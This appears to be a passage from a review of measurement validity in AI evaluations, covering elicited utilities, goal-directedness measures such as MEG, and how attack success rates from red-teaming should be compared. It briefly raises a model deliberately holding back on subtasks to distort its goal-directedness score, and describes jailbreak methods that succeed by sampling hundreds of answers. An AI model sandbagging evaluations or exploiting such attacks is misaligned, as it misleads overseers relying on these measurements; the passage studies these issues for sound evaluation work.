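Suppose the model values x at $500 and y at $650, and their prices are $400 and $500. The surplus is $100 for x and $150 for y, so the price of y could rise by $50 before the two offers were equally good. An estimate of $90 for that increase would be consistent with ranking y above x, but it would contradict the stated values.

The researchers allowed every item its own value, with no assumption about which features matter, and still rejected a single set of values for all six models. The best-fitting values missed the models' average answers by 1.6–6.1% of the typical price for flights and apartments, and by 18.9–44.9% for hotels. The order of the offers was much more stable than the amounts. The direct answer differed significantly from the one calculated from two separate values in 41.7–87.5% of cases, depending on the model, but the two clearly favoured opposite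 offers in only 2.1–12.5%.

These judgments describe a hypothetical person, so they don't refute claims about a model's own values. Ford and colleagues also assume that a dollar is worth the same at any price, and they have no human answers for comparison. But the study shows that consistent rankings don't guarantee consistent magnitudes, so an evaluator who wants to use the magnitudes has to test them separately.

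### Do models work harder for outcomes they prefer?

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether elicited utilities influence behaviour outside the choice task. They fitted utilities for seven language models in four domains: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals, and political policies. The 28 fits predicted held-out choices with 94.4% accuracy on average. Zhou and Ackerman then had the models write essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures as competition entries, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won.

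In each of 8,400 pairs of entries, one entry was written for a prompt that offered an outcome from the top third of the model's own ranking, and the other for a prompt that offered one from the bottom third. Three judge models compared the entries without seeing the offered outcomes. The researchers also tested other changes to the prompt to check that the models could write better or worse and that the judges would notice.

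| First entry compared with second | First entry's win rate, excluding ties | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-utility outcome, low-utility outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Told to make a great effort, not told | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| Told it is "world-class", told it is "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome, no stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The main comparison uses only thirds of a ranking, so its null result holds under every monotone transformation. The researchers also checked whether larger utility gaps produced a larger advantage, and found no reliable trend. This second check depends on the scale, because recoding the utilities would change which gaps count as large.

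More than half of the 8,400 pairs ended in ties, so the win rate describes only the minority in which the judges saw a difference. The harmful outcomes show that a promised consequence can affect the writing, although their effect may come from training against particular topics. The experiment makes it less likely that a high elicited utility works as an incentive, at least for writing quality, but it doesn't rule out an influence on other decisions. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier work in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and some of their refusals, and the largest models in *Utility Engineering* chose their highest-utility option in over 60% of open-ended questions. Choosing an outcome and working harder for it are different behaviours, so a utility scale fitted to one needn't predict the other.

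### A benchmark that chooses its own scale

Evaluators sometimes choose a scale so that severe errors count for more. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains 15,000 questions. A model should answer half of them and refuse the other half because information is missing or a premise is false. A correct answer or an appropriate refusal earns 1 point, and an unnecessary refusal loses 2. A wrong answer, or any answer to a question that calls for refusal, loses L points, where L differs between questions.

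To find L, language models looked at four questions at a time and picked the ones where an error would have the greatest and the least consequences. A Bradley-Terry fit turned these picks into a score η for each question, and the researchers set

L = 2 × e^(η − median η)

The costs run from 0.07 to 105, with a median of 2 and a mean of 5.1. Lei and colleagues use this formula because it makes every cost positive without another parameter and turns equal differences in η into equal ratios of cost, which they consider broadly consistent with research on how people perceive magnitudes. They chose 2 for the median because studies of monetary choices find that people weigh losses about twice as heavily as gains.

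The main argument given for weighting errors by e^(η) is that this is a question's "worth" in the Bradley-Terry model. The ratio of two questions' worths is the odds that judges will pick one over the other. If they pick a question about drug doses over one about film history 99 times out of 100, an error on the first counts 99 times as much. But judges may agree that often because the comparison is easy, as when nearly every annotator notices a spelling mistake, and not because the difference in harm is large.

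The final score, UtilityAUC, averages a model's points over different limits on how many of its answers are kept, with refusals replacing the rest. This average is then rescaled so that 0 is the worst possible score and 1 the best. The published accuracies and answer rates are enough to recalculate the main comparison with a penalty of 2 points for every error.

| Model | UtilityAUC, published costs | UtilityAUC, every error costs 2 |
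|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | **0.823** | 0.781 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.820 | 0.770 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.813 | **0.789** |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.779 | 0.754 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.773 | 0.755 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 0.768 | 0.757 |

The same six models rank highest among the 20 either way, but Gemini 3 Flash moves from third place to first. A constant cost isn't an increasing function of η, but any increasing function that keeps all costs between 1.92 and 2.08 also puts Gemini 3 Flash first. Some monotone transformations therefore change the published order at the top.

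Such a flat function would be a strange choice, since it penalizes a wrong drug dose almost the same as a wrong film title. Less extreme functions might also change the leader. If all errors carry the same penalty, Gemini 3 Flash stays ahead of 3.6 Flash until that penalty reaches about 2.7. Halving the exponent in the formula would keep the order of the questions and the median of 2, shrink the range to about 0.4–14.5, and reduce the mean to at most 3.2. The leader would then depend on which questions each model got wrong.

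Other comparisons depend less on the choice of penalties. GPT-5.6 Sol answers more of the answerable questions correctly than any other model tested, but Gemini 3.6 Flash scores higher overall, 0.823 against 0.730. A different set of penalties could reverse this only if it penalizes Gemini's errors, on average, more than twice as heavily as Sol's. The benchmark's claim that accuracy and utility can diverge is therefore better supported than its choice of winner.

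Lei and colleagues varied the penalty for unnecessary refusals and found that the ranking changed little for penalties between 0.5 and 4, more clearly at 8 and above, and substantially at 16 and above. They report no such test for the exponential formula. They also compared the language models' judgements with those of 25 people on 1,500 questions and found a rank correlation of 0.71, which supports the order of the costs but provides no evidence about their ratios.

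## Can goal pursuit be measured without choosing a utility scale?

A fitted utility function describes what a system prefers, but not how strongly the system pursues it. An evaluator may need to know how strongly, for instance to tell whether a new model pursues an unwanted goal harder than the old one did. A measure of pursuit should not depend on the choice of utility scale, but the gain in expected utility does. Suppose a cleaning robot raises the expected utility of a room's condition from 2 to 5, a gain of 3, or 150%. If we multiply all the utilities by 10 and add 7, the gain becomes 30, or 111%, even though the preferences and the robot's behavior are the same.

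### Optimization power in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) avoids utilities altogether. The evaluator needs only a preference order over outcomes and a baseline, meaning the probability of each outcome if nothing were steering towards the goal. The optimization power of an outcome is then

bits = −log₂(baseline probability of an outcome at least as good)

If a room left alone would be tidy with probability 1/1,024, a robot that tidies it exerts 10 bits of optimization. Any transformation of the utilities that preserves their order leaves this number unchanged, because the formula uses only the order.

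Most systems don't produce the same outcome every time, so we have to average the bits over their outcomes, and this causes a problem for the measure. Suppose three outcomes have utilities 0, 3 and 4, and each has a baseline probability of one third. The worst outcome scores 0 bits, the middle one 0.58 and the best 1.58.

| System | Expected utility | Average bits |
|---|---|---|
| Always gets the middle outcome | 3 | 0.58 |
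| Gets the worst or the best, on a coin flip | 2 | 0.79 |

The coin flip gets more bits even though its expected utility is lower, and is even below the baseline's 2.33. Averaging bits amounts to using a different utility function, which assigns 0, 0.58 and 1.58 to the worst, middle and best outcomes. The step from middle to best is larger than the step from worst to middle in this function, but only a third as large in the original. The measure therefore still uses gaps between outcomes, but they come from the baseline instead of the evaluator.

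Changing the baseline changes the gaps between the outcomes' scores. With probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%, the middle outcome scores 2.32 bits and the coin flip 1.66, which reverses their order. When the number of outcomes is finite, Yudkowsky allows the evaluator to count them, so the result depends on how finely the evaluator divides them. For example, splitting the worst outcome into eight equally bad versions and counting each one produces this 80–10–10 baseline. If the eight versions share the original outcome's probability instead, the split doesn't change the scores.

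An ordering of outcomes often isn't enough to rank two lotteries over them. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) points out that a similar problem arises when a process unfolds over time, even if nothing is random. The evaluator has to decide whether to judge the final state, the worst state or some other point along the way, and an ordering provides no way to average them.

Yudkowsky's essay also mentions a version for known utility functions, which measures how improbable it is for a plan to have an expected utility this high. Positive affine transformations don't affect this measure because they keep the plans in the same order. If the baseline treats all lotteries over the three outcomes as equally likely, a quarter of them have an expected utility of at least 3, so the middle outcome scores 2 bits. Two thirds have at least 2, so the coin flip scores 0.58 bits. But if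 the baseline contains only three plans, each guaranteeing a different outcome, both score 0.58 bits.

Yudkowsky treats a high score as evidence that something is optimizing. But a comment under his essay points out that if any optimizer would exert at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence against one, even though chance would do as well only one time in 1,024. The evidence depends on how well each hypothesis predicts the outcome.

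### Six requirements that leave only expected utility

Another approach is to write down what a measure should do and see which formulas remain. Let p be the baseline distribution over a finite list of outcomes, q the distribution the system brings about, and u the utility function. Six requirements for a measure M(p, q, u) look reasonable:

1. Small changes in p, q or u cause only small changes in M.
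2. Multiplying u by a positive number doesn't change M.
3. Adding a constant to u doesn't change M.
4. M is zero if q and p have the same expected utility.
5. Of two systems with the same baseline, the one with the higher expected utility gets the higher M.
6. If a system behaves like one system with probability λ and like another otherwise, its M is the average of theirs, with weights λ and 1 − λ.

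The first requirement has to exclude utility functions that value all outcomes equally, because requirement 2 keeps M unchanged as u shrinks towards such a function, while requirement 4 makes M zero once u reaches it. Average bits meet requirements 2, 3 and 6 and fail the others.

Requirement 6 does most of the work. Every distribution is a mixture of sure outcomes, so M has to be the average of some score f(x) for each outcome x. By requirement 5, averages of f put all distributions in the same order as averages of u. The uniqueness part of the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem then makes f a positive affine transformation of u. Requirement 4 sets its zero, since f must average zero under p. What remains is

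M = (expected utility under q − expected utility under p) / s

where s is a positive number that may depend on p and u. Requirements 2 and 3 add that s must double when u doubles and stay put when u shifts. Conversely, any continuous s with these properties satisfies all six requirements.

So the evaluator can still choose only the unit. One choice for s is the range of u, the gap between the best and worst outcomes, which gives the middle outcome a score of 0.17 and the coin flip −0.08. Changing the unit never changes the order or the ratio of the scores of two systems with the same goal and baseline. The size of a single score means much less because it depends on the unit. For example, listing an outcome with a utility of −96 that never happens widens the range from 4 to 100 and lowers the 0.17 to 0.007.

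This is disappointing for anyone who hoped for a new quantity comparable to Shannon's measure of information, because M is just expected utility with a chosen zero and unit. It can still be useful if the unit means something. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, divide by what the model could have gained:

goal-directedness = (actual return − random return) / (return with full use of capabilities − random return)

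Suppose a model must build a tall tower from two blocks. Random choices give 15 cm on average, the model builds 17 cm, and its skill at measuring blocks would have allowed 18 cm. It gained 2 of the 3 cm available to it above the random average, so it scores two thirds, and the score would be the same in millimetres. A less skilled model that builds 16 cm, and could not have done better, scores 1. The second model scores higher despite its shorter tower because the measure rewards effort.

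To estimate capabilities, they tested each model on subtasks, such as measuring a single block, and simulated how well it would do on the full task if it performed every part as well as it had performed the subtasks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only a step in a larger task. Most fell short of full goal-directedness with five blocks or fewer. The estimate assumes that short subtasks need less goal-directedness than long tasks. A model that held back on the subtasks too would look less capable than it is, and its score would be too high. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are out of date.

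### Giving up linearity

Scott Garrabrant proposed a measure that drops requirement 6 and keeps the rest. It asks for the smallest disturbance of the baseline that would have done at least as well as the system did:

M = the smallest D(p ‖ p′) over all distributions p′ with at least the expected utility of q

D is the KL divergence, measured here in bits. RLHF uses the same divergence to penalize drift. If the system does worse than the baseline, M is negative, and its absolute value is the smallest D(q ‖ p′) over distributions p′ that are at least as good as the baseline.

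In the three-outcome example, the smallest change that raises the expected utility from 2.33 to 3 moves the probabilities from a third each to 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. The system that always gets the middle outcome therefore scores 0.14 bits, and the coin flip scores −0.02. Rescaling or shifting the utilities doesn't change these scores, because the utilities are used only to decide which distributions are at least as good as which others.

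Under this measure, a system that always gets the best outcome scores infinity, because D(p ‖ p′) is infinite when p′ gives zero probability to an outcome that has positive probability under p. The score also still depends on which outcomes are listed. Suppose someone adds a jackpot with a utility of 1,000 and a baseline probability of zero. Giving the jackpot a probability of 0.07% is enough to raise the expected utility to 3, so the middle outcome's score falls from 0.14 to about 0.001 bits. Using D(p′ ‖ p) instead would exclude jackpots with zero baseline probability.

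Requirements 4 and 5 are also open to doubt. Someone who wants money can take an easy job or commit a difficult robbery that brings in less. Under Requirement 5, the job involves more optimization, which is right if the measure should count only useful results but not if it should capture difficulty. A more radical view is that optimization is just movement up an ordering of outcomes, as in evolution, and that only agents choosing between gambles need utilities. On that view, the coin flip isn't a counterexample. But AI systems produce lotteries over outcomes, so comparing them usually requires the utility gaps between outcomes.

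### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It is based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour.

1. For every level of expected utility that some policy could reach, find the most random policy that reaches it. These policies cover every degree of competence and assume nothing else about the system.
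2. Among them, find the policy π′ that best predicts what the system does.
3. Subtract the accuracy of a uniform guess.

In symbols, MEG is the largest value, over the policies from step 1, of the average of

log π′(action) − log(1 / number of available actions)

summed over the system's decisions. The average runs over what the system actually does.

The paper's example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it −1. For a single decision, the policies from step 1 choose each action with a probability proportional to e^(β × expected utility), where β sets how consistently they pick the better action. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best-fitting β is ln 2, which gives that action a probability of 80%. The average log probability of the mouse's actions is −0.50 under this policy and −0.69 under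 a uniform guess, so MEG is the difference, 0.19, using natural logarithms. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69.

Fitting β is what removes the scale. The next table shows what would happen if the evaluator fixed β at 1 instead.

| Mouse gets the cheese | β = 1, utilities ±1 | β = 1, utilities ±2 | Fitted β, either scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| 80% of the time | 0.17 | −0.13 | 0.19 |

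If β is fixed, doubling the utilities makes the perfect mouse look more goal-directed and the imperfect one look worse than random. Fitting β avoids this, because doubling the utilities then halves the fitted β and leaves the predictions unchanged.

The general proof replaces u with a × u + b, where a isn't zero. Policies with equal expected utility under u also have equal expected utility under a × u + b, so the groups of policies don't change. The most random policy in each group is therefore the same, and so is the best prediction.

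This argument doesn't require a to be positive. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, and a system that perfectly sabotages a goal can score as high as one that perfectly serves it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make the score negative for systems that do worse than random, which an alignment evaluator would certainly want.

MEG still depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities. Suppose three actions guarantee outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4. If MEG is made negative for policies that do worse than choosing uniformly at random, always choosing the middle outcome has a score of 0.085, and a coin flip between the other two has a score of −0.019. Changing the utilities to 0, 1 and 4 keeps their order, but the scores become −0.085 and 0.019.

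For tasks with many steps, the algorithm starts with some β and works backwards from the last step to find the matching policy. It raises β if the system gets more utility than this policy, and lowers β if the system gets less. Accuracy has a single peak as β varies, so the search finds the maximum. When the goal is unknown, the algorithm also adjusts a neural network that represents the utility function. That search can get stuck at a local maximum, so it gives only a lower bound.

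MacDermott and colleagues tried both versions in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent has to cross from one top corner to the other without falling off a cliff along the top edge, and wind sometimes pushes it towards the cliff.

| Policy | MEG for the true reward | MEG for a fitted utility function |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, goal of 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, goal of 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
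| Optimal, goal of 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Optimal, goal of 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| 10% random moves | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 50% random moves | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 90% random moves | 0.008 | 0.09 |

The score for the true reward mostly falls as the goal gets larger, because a larger goal is easier to reach by accident and reaching it is weaker evidence of pursuit. The fitted score stays high because the optimal policy heads for the nearest goal squares, which looks like the pursuit of a narrower goal. In the first row, the fitted score is lower than the true reward's score. A complete search over a broad enough class of functions would find a score at least as high as the true reward's, so the lower bound isn't always tight.

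The row with 10% random moves is the most worrying, because an agent that mostly moves optimally scores only 2.4 for the goal it is pursuing. This is probably because MEG's policies make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, while this agent moves randomly as often beside the cliff as anywhere else. MEG doesn't depend on the utility scale, but it assumes a particular pattern of errors, much as Bradley-Terry does.

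### What the evaluator still has to choose

MEG needs no baseline distribution over outcomes, but its uniform guess over actions serves as a baseline instead. Adding a second, equivalent way of going right raises the perfect mouse's score from 0.69 to 0.75, although the mouse gets the cheese no more often than before.

The choice of variables matters more. A deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions if the class of utility functions is broad enough, so MacDermott and colleagues see little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs. A low score is misleading if the system is pursuing something the evaluator left out. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a system's decisions affect a distant outcome only through a nearer variable, the system is at least as goal-directed towards the nearer variable as towards the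 distant outcome. An evaluator can therefore look for signs of long-term goals in short-term effects.

A measure that only records whether an agent reaches its goal can miss that the agent also moves towards other objects. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, walk to a goal square in grids drawn as text. Reflecting, rotating or transposing the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference to any of their measures. When they added a useless key, the agent still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17%. 75% of its wasted moves went towards the key, though they don't report how many would have done so by chance. In another layout with two equally short routes, the agent collected a useless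 key 67.3% of the time.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of their arguments is that when a maze has no cheese, everything a mouse does in it is equally goal-directed towards cheese. This isn't much of a problem for MEG, which gives all of these behaviours a score of zero, meaning no evidence of pursuit. Their argument about granularity is stronger. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece, any piece, or an end to its hunger, and the same behaviour fits all three. The CliffWorld results show the same ambiguity between wide and narrow goals. Testing the mouse in new situations could separate some of these hypotheses, but the evaluator has to think of the hypotheses first.

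### Comparing systems with different goals

Scale invariance is enough to compare two systems that pursue the same goal under the same conditions, but not systems with different goals. Suppose each of two systems picks one of ten outcomes, and a random choice would make all ten equally likely. System 1's goal is one particular outcome, which it gets 50% of the time. System 2's goal is any of five outcomes, and it gets one of them 95% of the time. Each system's utility is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and each picks outcomes of equal utility equally often.

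| Measure | System 1 | System 2 | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in expected utility, divided by the range | 0.40 | 0.45 | System 2 |
| Gain, divided by the baseline standard deviation | 1.33 | 0.90 | System 1 |
| Average bits | 1.66 | 0.95 | System 1 |
| Garrabrant's measure, in bits | 0.53 | 1.20 | System 2 |
| MEG, in bits | 0.74 | 0.71 | System 1 |

Rescaling either system's utilities changes none of these numbers, but the measures still disagree. Each measure weights a rare success against a reliable one differently, just as each method of normalizing people's utilities weights one person against another differently.

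An evaluator has to decide what to measure before any formula can compare scores across tasks. If one copy of a system gets an easy task and another copy gets a nearly impossible one, the two should score the same on capability but differently on achievement. MEG measures neither of these. It measures how much evidence of goal pursuit the behaviour provides, and its maximum grows with the length of the task. One choice between two actions can yield at most 1 bit and forty such choices at most 40, so a higher score on the longer task may only mean that there was more behaviour to observe.

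## What should an evaluation declare and test before its verdict is trusted?

The measures of goal pursuit ranked two systems differently even though none of them depended on the utility scale, because each answered a different question. An evaluator therefore has to write down the question before checking whether the answer depends on arbitrary choices. The check has four steps:

1. State the claim, including what counts as an outcome, which systems it covers and under what conditions.
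2. List the redescriptions that should leave the claim true, and some changes that should affect it.
3. Apply each change and work out the verdict again.
4. Report the smallest change that reverses the verdict.

Perrier proposes a formal version of the first two steps, in which every claim comes with four declarations: the things measured and the relations between them, the number system, the rule that assigns the numbers, and the transformations that keep the same information. Suppose a leaderboard ranks models by honesty, and its creators declare that any increasing transformation of the scores keeps the same information. Readers can then see that "twice as honest" doesn't follow from the scores. But a declaration isn't evidence, since a developer can declare that a ten-point scale has equal steps without having checked.

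The second step includes changes that should affect the result, because a metric that always reported a tie would pass every invariance test. To catch such a metric, an evaluator could replace some of a model's harmless answers with lethal advice and check that the model's score gets worse. The win rate can fail this test because it doesn't measure how harmful an answer is.

How to carry out the third step depends on the metric. Algebra can cover every transformation at once for a simple formula, but the evaluator has to rerun a judge model on the altered material. Trying a hundred random recodings of the scores can miss one that reverses the verdict, so it is better to search directly for the mildest recoding that does.

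### Does the type of scale dictate the statistics?

Many statisticians reject Stevens's shortcut of identifying the type of scale and then using only the statistics it permits. The best-known objection is a parable by Lord (1953), *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers*. A retired professor, who used to teach that nobody may add up test scores, sells shirt numbers to football teams from a machine. The freshmen complain that their 1,600 numbers are too low. A statistician finds that they average 50.3, against 54.3 for all the numbers in the machine, and calculates that a random draw would produce such a large gap less than 1% of the time. The professor protests that football numbers are only names. The statistician replies that the calculation doesn't depend on where the numbers came from.

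The statistician's conclusion is sound because it concerns whether the machine dispensed its numbers at random, and the averages are evidence about that. The same averages couldn't support the claim that the freshmen are worse players, because the university could have numbered the shirts differently.

Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, argue more generally that the type of scale depends on the question. They describe a reception where guests received raffle tickets numbered in order of arrival, and ticket 126 won. One guest compared the number with her own ticket, using it as a name, then remarked that there didn't seem to be 126 people in the room, using it as a count. One author, who held ticket 56, concluded that he had arrived too early to win, using the numbers as positions.

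They also object that the rules waste information. If a scale has nearly equal steps but a small calibration error, treating it as a ranking discards most of what it measures. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness is a standard example of an ordinal scale, but *Applied statistics*, a 2007 review, argues that its spacing isn't arbitrary, so an analysis may reasonably treat it as an interval scale. Larroulet Philippi, in *On Measurement Scales*, finds the division between ordinal and interval scales too coarse. A judge's ratings from 1 to 10 may well fall between the two.

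Even a ratio scale doesn't always determine which average to use. Velleman and Wilkinson cite duration and speed, which are both legitimate measures of a process but can give different statistical results. The same can happen with attacks on a chatbot, for example when each attempt at a given request has the same chance of success.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate per attempt on two requests | 50% and 10% | 25% and 25% |
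| Average success rate | 30% | **25%** |
| Average number of attempts needed | **6** | 4 |

B looks safer by the first average and A by the second. The evaluator has to decide whether the claim is about how often attacks succeed or how much work they take.

Scales still matter. Velleman and Wilkinson advise analysts to check, after reaching a conclusion, whether the scale it requires is plausible for the data. *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* (2021), which concerns search engines, describes a similar compromise in a recent textbook, where analysts may calculate freely as long as they claim no more than the scale supports. Checking afterwards suits exploratory research. When a model's release depends on the verdict, it is safer to settle the scale first, since a developer who has seen the results could choose the spacing that favours its own model.

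### What to do when a verdict fails the test

If a harmless redescription reverses the verdict, the evaluator has four main remedies.

| Remedy | Example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Use a statistic that is already invariant | Median or win rate | Ignores how large the gaps are |
| Canonicalize before comparing | Subtract each prompt's average score | Removes real differences if the list of harmless changes is wrong |
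| Fix the scale with anchors | Set "no harm" at 0 and a known minor harm at 1 | Needs evidence about the values of everything else |
| Report a range over admissible scales | Give the verdict for every plausible spacing | May produce no single winner |

Canonicalizing scores by subtracting each prompt's average removes an arbitrary zero, but if all the answers to a prompt about overdoses are dangerous, it also hides that fact. Using a range of scales is the most cautious choice when evidence about the scale is weak. Stochastic dominance is the special case of this approach in which every increasing scale gives the same order.

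Metrics that combine several scores are more constrained. Bosi, Sbaiz and Zuanon (2026), in *Characterizations of continuous adequate objective functions for ordinal or interval scaled data*, call an objective function adequate if admissible transformations never change which option it selects as best. Their theorem implies that if every score can have its own zero and unit, an adequate function can depend on only one score. They compare this score to the dictator in Kenneth Arrow's voting theorem.

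An example with two scores shows why. Suppose model A scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, model B scores 0 and 1, and the metric prefers A. Adding 50 to every helpfulness score gives A 51 and B 50. Multiplying every harmlessness score by 97 and adding 2 gives A 2 and B 99. An adequate metric must still prefer A. Shifting and rescaling the scores in this way can produce any other pair in which one model is more helpful and the other more harmless, so the metric must always prefer the more helpful one.

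Bosi and colleagues state the theorem for a single transformation shared by all components, but that version is too strong. Their proof transforms the components separately, and they show elsewhere in the paper that ordinary distances survive a shared transformation. Sums do too. Bosi and colleagues ask whether adequacy is too strict a requirement, and they plan to study smaller sets of transformations. In practice, an evaluator can either justify an exchange rate between the scores or report them separately.

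### Anchoring scales to people

Some researchers are trying to build scales whose numbers refer to something outside a particular benchmark. Zhou and colleagues' 18 demand scales measure a task's demands and a model's abilities in the same units. If a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because its second ability, 2, is below the 4 the task demands. This prediction depends only on which number is larger, so applying the same increasing function to the ability and the demand doesn't change it.

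Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, anchor these scales to the world's population. A task's level is

L = −log_B(share of people who would succeed)

Level 0 means that everyone succeeds at a task, and each level up divides the share of people who succeed by B. With B = 10, 1% of people could do a level 2 task and 0.1% could do a level 3 task. With B = 4, one person in 64 could do a level 3 task. The researchers therefore estimate B separately for each capability. Without this correction, comparing a model's level 3 in reasoning with its level 3 in knowledge would be misleading.

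The main limitation is that nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity. The researchers took results from school assessments and cognitive tests, described the test takers to a language model, and asked it to estimate how the whole world would do. To check the method, they had the model extrapolate from subgroups to full samples with known results. The best prompts produced low errors and mostly preserved the order of the questions. This supports the method for populations like those in the samples, but it can't confirm the much larger extrapolation to everyone else.

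Human anchors also suit capability better than alignment. Scoring misconduct by how few people would behave that way in the same situation would measure rarity, and rare behaviour isn't always harmful. An elaborate insult might be rarer than a careless mistake with a medicine and do far less damage.

### Ten attempts are a different measurement

AI companies often test safety by red teaming, in which people or programs try to make a model misbehave. The usual result is an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack works. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set two conditions that together justify comparing such rates. The quantities the rates are meant to measure must be comparable, and each rate must measure its quantity accurately.

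Comparability fails when one test counts a single attempt and another counts a success if any of several attempts works. If every attempt has probability p of succeeding, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 0.1 and K = 10, this is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. One evaluator could report 10% and another 65% for the same system without either making a mistake. A simple conversion works here only because every request has the same chance of success. The next table shows what happens when the chances vary between requests.

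| System | Chance of success per attempt | One attempt | Any of ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% on every request | 10% | 65% |
| B | 100% on one request in ten, 0% on the rest | 10% | **10%** |
| C | 100% on one request in five, 0% on the rest | 20% | 20% |

Systems A and B are equally safe against one attempt, but A is far more vulnerable to ten. A is safer than C against one attempt but less safe against ten. Because the one-attempt and ten-attempt attack success rates can rank systems in opposite orders, no increasing function converts one rate into the other. The evaluator needs the success rate for each request and has to say whether the claim concerns attackers who try once or keep trying.

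Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in published research. One study reported that a method called Generation Exploitation succeeded on 89% of requests and an older method, GCG, on 31%. Generation Exploitation sampled 392 answers to each request and kept the most promising one, while GCG got a single answer. A method with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

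They then sent harmful requests, with no special attack, to Llama 2 7B Chat, a 2023 model. Sampling 50 answers per request, with a setting that makes answers very random, gave a success rate of 83%. The best of 17 published attacks had reached 88% on the same model, although with a different judge, and many of the others did worse than simple repetition. The model is out of date, but a newer attack that gets many attempts still needs a comparison with the same kind of requests repeated without an attack.

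Results can be inaccurate even if everyone counts attempts the same way. Suppose attacks on each of two systems truly succeed half the time, and a judge model classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks the judge recognizes | 76% | 90% |
| Failed attacks the judge calls successful | 16% | 30% |
| Measured success rate | 46% | 60% |

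B looks less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes on its answers. Equal overall accuracy doesn't prevent this, so Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each system. They also cite a study in which changing the judge reversed the ranking of two models. A rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%.

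Some of the requests used to test a model may also not be harmful. One set of supposedly harmful requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the set's ten requests about political activities clearly called for an answer that would violate OpenAI's policy. A model that answers the others isn't necessarily unsafe, so a high rate of answering requests in this set is weak evidence about safety.

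### Why multiplying by a severity grade can mislead

Attack success rates usually treat all successes as equally bad. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on such pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled justification for the levels. The other 22 use their designers' own judgement or a language model's labels, or give no reason.

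Yu and colleagues recommend defining risk as safety engineers do, as severity multiplied by likelihood. But when severity is an ordinal grade, this product has no fixed meaning, because the grades specify only an order. Suppose model A causes level 1 harm in 10% of its answers, model B causes level 3 harm in 4%, and all their other answers are harmless and score 0. Model B then has the higher risk, 0.12 against 0.10. Adding 1 to every harmful level keeps the grades in the same order, but now model A has the higher risk, 0.20 against 0.16.

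| Numbers for levels 1 and 3 | Model A | Model B | Riskier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 0.10 | 0.12 | B |
| 2 and 4 | 0.20 | 0.16 | A |
| 0.1 and 1 | 0.01 | 0.04 | B |

Adding 1 to each harmful level, as in the second row, reverses the verdict. Multiplying severity by likelihood gives harmless answers a severity of zero, so the severity of harmful answers must be measured from that zero. The ratios between severities must also be meaningful. Otherwise, we can't tell whether B's risk is 20% higher than A's, as in the first row, or four times as high, as in the third.

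The third row uses values from the researchers' own example, a test of how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental health problems. They started with four levels of need, numbered 0 to 3, and used expert judgement to convert them to 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. A case at the highest level then counts as much as ten at level 1, instead of three. The experts could be wrong, but others can see the assumption and dispute it. Yu and colleagues ask all designers to say whether their levels represent equal steps, rapidly growing harm or a threshold for catastrophe.

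Multiplying two frequencies doesn't have this problem. Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of requests about self-harm and 4.9% of hateful or toxic ones. Yu and colleagues multiplied these rates by how often each kind of request appears in a collection of real conversations, which gave about 1 and 7 unrefused requests per 100,000 queries. Both factors are proportions with a true zero, so the product is meaningful, provided the requests in the test resemble real ones.

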